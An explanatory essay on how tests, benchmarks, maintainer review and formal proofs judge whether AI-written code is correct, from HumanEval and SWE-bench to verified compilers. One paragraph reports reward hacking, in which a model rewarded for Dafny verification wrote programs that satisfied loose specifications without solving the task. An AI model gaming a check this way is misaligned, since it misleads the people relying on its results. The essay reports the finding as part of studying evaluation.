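HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems that researchers have used since 2021 to score models. One problem asks for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, show a solution by ChatGPT that fails in the same way as this shorter version:

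```
def common(a, b):
    both = sorted(x for x in a if x in b)
    return list(set(both))
```

The second line finds the common elements and sorts them. The third turns them into a set, which removes repeats, and then back into a list. But a Python set has no guaranteed order. In the usual version of Python, a small set normally stores the whole number n in slot n mod 8 (the remainder when n is divided by 8) and lists its members slot by slot. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 therefore happen to come out in order, and HumanEval's tests used numbers like these. If both lists are 6, 8, 1, the 8 goes into slot 0 and the function returns 8, 1, 6. Sorting after removing the repeats would fix the bug.

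The coding benchmark HumanEval had fewer than ten tests per problem on average. Liu and colleagues raised this to 764 by having ChatGPT write tricky inputs and a program make many variations of them. They compared each solution's outputs with those of a reference solution. The largest drop in score among 26 models was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many tries each model had, and two open models overtook ChatGPT. Some of the benchmark's human-written reference solutions were also wrong.

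### Tests of fixes to real software

Models soon solved most short problems, so researchers moved to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code. Hidden tests then check whether the patch fixes the problem without breaking features that worked before.

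In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined patches that three AI tools had written and that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran each project's other tests too, 7.8% of the patches failed. They also had a model write new tests to compare each patch with the developers' fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently.

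In one example, a geometry program reported ordinary coordinates as imaginary when a certain setting was off. The developers corrected the check, but the AI tool's patch skipped it whenever the setting was off. This stopped the false errors but also let imaginary coordinates through.

A differing patch isn't always wrong, since a vague report can allow more than one reasonable fix. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches and judged 28.6% certainly incorrect. After including patches that failed the projects' own tests, they estimated that about 11% of the patches originally counted as passing were wrong.

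*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar audit of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. The model's patches passed the tests on 85.0% of the 500 tasks, but AI auditors found no difference from the developers' fix on only 58.2% of the tasks. So about 32% of the passing patches differed from that fix in some case, and the audit counted every difference as a failure. If only 28.6% of the differing patches were certainly wrong, as in the earlier sample, about 9% of the passing patches would be failures. The 28.6% may not apply to a different model and audit, but the result clearly depends a lot on whether every difference counts as an error.

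Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which the company's o3 model did not consistently solve. It found that at least 59.4% of the 138, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI also warned that models may have seen the problems and solutions during training, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

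It later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the new benchmark's 731 public tasks. Human engineers identified 249 as broken, while AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, and others let incomplete solutions pass. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The best models had scored 80.3%, so if that estimate is right, at least a tenth of the tasks were broken but still counted as solved.

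### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

A project's maintainers may reject a patch even if it works. METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied this in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it means accepting it into the project.) Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, without being told who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted.

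The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches, although all of them had passed the tests and an earlier review, which suggests that maintainers often disagree about what is good enough. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a 34% approval rate would become an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' approval rates were still about 24 percentage points below their automated test scores, and roughly half of the models' patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

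Some rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked, but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, so the rejection rate is not an error rate. METR also warns that the study is not a fair comparison of people and models, because the models had one try, while human developers usually revise their patches after feedback. With only 47 human patches, the true human approval rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%.

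People sometimes accept incorrect human fixes too. In "How Do Fixes Become Bugs?" (2011), Zuoning Yin and colleagues sampled bug fixes from four large operating systems and found that at least 14.8% to 24.4% of them, depending on the system, were incorrect and affected users. These rates are higher than Wang and colleagues' estimate of 11% for AI patches, but operating systems are much harder to repair than most of the code in SWE-bench, and users had years to discover the mistakes.

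### Vulnerabilities and other defects

Several academic studies have looked for security vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could exploit. In "Asleep at the Keyboard?" (2022), Hammond Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, complete programs in 89 situations that invite well-known security mistakes. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. The study didn't give the tasks to people, so it doesn't show whether models write less secure code than people do, though it is often cited as evidence that they do.

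Owura Asare, Meiyappan Nagappan and N. Asokan made a more direct comparison in "Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?" (2023). They took places in real C and C++ projects where a developer had introduced a vulnerability that someone later fixed, deleted the relevant lines and let Copilot fill them in. Copilot reproduced the vulnerability about 33% of the time, reproduced the fix about 25% of the time and otherwise wrote something else. The researchers had selected only places where the human developer made a mistake, so the result doesn't show that Copilot was safer. A second human would probably have avoided many of those mistakes too. Copilot might also have seen the vulnerable or the fixed code in its training data.

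Experiments that assign people to work with or without an AI assistant avoid this selection problem, but their results differ. "Lost at C" (Sandoval et al., 2023) had 58 students write a shopping-list program in C. Those with an assistant produced serious security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without one. "Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?" (Perry et al., 2023) gave 47 people several security tasks. Those with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. The tasks may explain the difference, since the second study's involved subjects such as encryption, where a plausible answer can be dangerous. Neither study tested a model working alone.

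The largest comparison, "Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code" (2025) by Domenico Cotroneo, Cristina Improta and Pietro Liguori, ran automatic analysis tools on more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java. The models' code was simpler and more repetitive than the human code and contained more serious vulnerabilities, but the human code had more problems that would make it hard to maintain. However, these tools flag suspicious patterns, not confirmed failures, and code from public projects may have had years of review and repair.

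The comparison also depends on whether defects are counted per line or per task. Suppose a person solves a task in 100 lines and a model needs 200, and both leave one defect in every 100 lines. Their rates per line are equal, but the model's solution has twice as many defects. All these studies used models that are now obsolete, so they are better evidence about how to compare models with people than about the models of late 2026.

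### Programs that fail on the same inputs

One way to check a program without a reference solution is to have several people or models write it separately and compare the outputs. Engineers once hoped to build very reliable systems by running several such programs and taking a majority vote. They calculated the reliability of these systems by assuming that the programs would fail independently.

In "An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming" (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After a program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

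Most of the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. A program with that failure rate still has a 14% chance of passing 200 random tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs, eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, more than one would have failed on only about 130 inputs.

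Their published counts also show what this does to a vote among three programs, if we count the vote as wrong whenever at least two of them fail:

| | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One program, on average | About 700 |
| Vote among three, with the actual failures | About 37 |
| Vote among three, if failures were independent | About 1 |

Voting made failures about 19 times rarer, but if the programs had failed independently, failures would have been hundreds of times rarer. A later analysis found that the programmers had sometimes made the same mistake, and sometimes made logically unrelated mistakes that affected the same inputs. Some inputs are harder to handle, so programs written separately can still fail on the same ones.

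Agreement between programs is therefore evidence of correctness, but weaker evidence than the number of programs suggests. It is weakest on unusual inputs, where a user most needs it. This also applies to programs written by different models, which tend to share errors too.

### What a proof about a program covers

A proof can cover every input, but it needs a specification. For a single function, this usually consists of a precondition, which describes the inputs the function has to handle, and a postcondition, which describes what must be true of the result. A specification for the function above could be:

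- Precondition: a and b are finite lists of whole numbers.
- Postcondition: each number in the result is greater than the one before it, and a number appears in the result exactly when it appears in both a and b.

`sorted(set(a) & set(b))` meets this specification. The expression `set(a) & set(b)` contains exactly the numbers in both lists, each of them once. Sorting puts them in increasing order without adding or removing any. Since there are no repeats, each number is greater than the one before it. This argument doesn't depend on which lists are given, so it applies to every pair.

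An attempt to prove the faulty version correct would fail at the code's last line. The proof would need the fact that turning a set into a list keeps the numbers in order, which Python doesn't guarantee. The tests passed because the numbers happened to come out in order, but a proof can't rely on behavior that isn't in the specification of a set.

Languages such as Dafny and Verus let programmers write conditions beside the code and leave much of the proof to an automatic solver. Lean's kernel checks a complete proof.

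### Specifications that wrong code can satisfy

A proof is only as useful as the specification. Suppose the postcondition above required only that the returned numbers increase and that each appear in both lists. A function that ignored its input and always returned an empty list would satisfy this, and a sound checker would accept the proof. A precondition can cause the same problem. If it required both lists to be empty, the useless function would meet even the full postcondition.

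In real software, it is easy to leave a necessary requirement out of a specification. Ma and colleagues describe a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib that cut off parts of some histograms. The repaired code has to find a box around a set of points. Their postcondition requires every point to lie within the box and each side to touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, a program could satisfy the postcondition by returning an enormous box for every histogram, which would make the plot too small to read.

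Models often write checks that are true but don't catch bugs. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a program that merges overlapping time intervals but sorts them by end time instead of start time. A model might add a check that the number of intervals is at least zero, which is true for both the correct program and the faulty one. In the paper's tests, about 63% of the checks that the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B added to correct programs held when the programs ran, but the checks caught only about 26% of deliberately introduced bugs.

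Training can encourage models to exploit weak specifications. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded a model when Dafny verified its programs. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of the programs satisfied loose specifications without solving the intended problem. Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and changed the training so that the model could respond to error messages. The share of verified programs then rose from 9.7% to 31.1%, which is a smaller gain but a better measure of the model's ability.

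### Results for code, proofs and specifications

Writing verified software involves three tasks: stating what the program must do, writing the program, and proving that it meets the stated requirements. Benchmarks such as *VERINA* (2025) measure these tasks separately, and models' results differ greatly from task to task.

Current models are very good at writing code and proving it correct when someone else supplies the specification. In February 2026, *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported results on 77 classical algorithms in three languages. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. By October, *MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) had found that ordinary coding agents using any of four newer models solved 69 to 71 of the 77 in Lean. The paper's own system, in which a coordinator directs several agents and revises the plan when a proof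 fails, solved 75 or 76. Every agent solved all 189 problems in the Verina benchmark.

Specifications are harder to assess, partly because people make mistakes in them too. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adapts 161 HumanEval problems to Lean and gives each a human-written reference specification. The benchmark is designed to exclude specifications that a useless program could meet. For *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had three AI systems audit CLEVER and found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications. CLEVER's creators reviewed each finding and accepted them all.

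In 48 of the 80 cases, the writer had expressed the idea incorrectly in Lean. Writers often used "and" instead of "if ... then". For example, "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest member" becomes "the list is not empty, and the result is its largest member". No program can satisfy the second version when the list is empty.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a valid specification for 147 of the same 161 problems on its first attempt. This comparison somewhat favors the model, because AI systems also judged which specifications were valid, although Sosso and colleagues inspected their judgments. Claude also proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed human specifications. Those proofs are sound, but they don't establish that the programs satisfy the original descriptions.

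Results are less favorable on larger projects. Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write specifications for the issues in SWE-bench Verified, and AI auditors passed only 56%. Most of the faulty specifications described some of the affected functions correctly but left out others. Writing its own specification also didn't help the model fix more issues. When the researchers gave it a correct one, its success rate on the hidden tests rose from 85% to about 95%. Part of this gain came from learning which functions to change, since that alone raised the rate to about 88%.

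*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counted a program as a success only if it met the model's own specification and that specification covered the whole requirement. Across four models and four programming languages, 71% of the programs passed verification, but only about 44% met both conditions. In C, Claude Sonnet 5 produced 73 verified programs for 100 problems, but only 30 of those programs had a complete specification.

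The table shows how much depends on who supplies the specification.

| Benchmark | What the model received | Best or typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Verina | A formal specification | Code and proof for 189 of 189 problems |
| AlgoVeri, in Lean | A formal specification | Code and proof for up to 76 of 77 problems |
| CLEVER | A description in English | Valid specification, code and proof for 151 of 157 feasible problems |
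| Qian and colleagues | A description in English | Complete specification and verified code for 65.5% of problems, with extra rounds of repair |
| SWE-Proof | A formal specification for a real issue | Working patch and verified code for about 94% of issues |
| SWE-Proof | The issue and the project's code | Sound and complete specification for 56% of issues |

The SWE-Proof guarantee has a gap even when the specification is correct. In its Lean version, for example, the proof covers a Lean program, but the project runs a Python patch. AI judges decide whether the two do the same thing, and the proof assumes that the functions the patch calls behave as described.

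### What proof prevents in practice

Trying to prove a program correct can expose a bug that tests missed. Li and colleagues describe a task about flow through a network. Two Claude models wrote the standard textbook algorithm for it, which passed all the tests. When the system couldn't finish the proof, one of its agents found that the program violated its specification on a network with a repeated link. The algorithm is correct for the textbook problem, but this specification treated repeated links differently. With one of the models, the system then repaired the program and proved the new version correct.

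Evidence also comes from software in use. CompCert, the verified compiler by Xavier Leroy mentioned earlier, translates C programs. Its main guarantee is that the translation preserves the program's behavior. In "Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues generated random C programs, translated each with several compilers and compared how the translated programs behaved. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some programs and silently mistranslated others.

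Random tests found mistranslations in CompCert, but they came from outside the verified part. Some were in the first stage of translation, which Leroy's team had not verified at the time. Another problem arose because the formal description of one processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. After the developers fixed these errors, about six years of computing time spent on testing turned up no more mistranslations. The other compilers had many errors in the stages that CompCert's proof covers. Their more complicated optimizations probably account for some of the difference, but CompCert's results are still strong evidence that the proof worked.

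Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in three verified systems that coordinate groups of computers. Their paper, "An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (2017), reports 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and, most often, the unverified code that connected the verified parts to the network and the disk. Some could crash servers or return wrong results.
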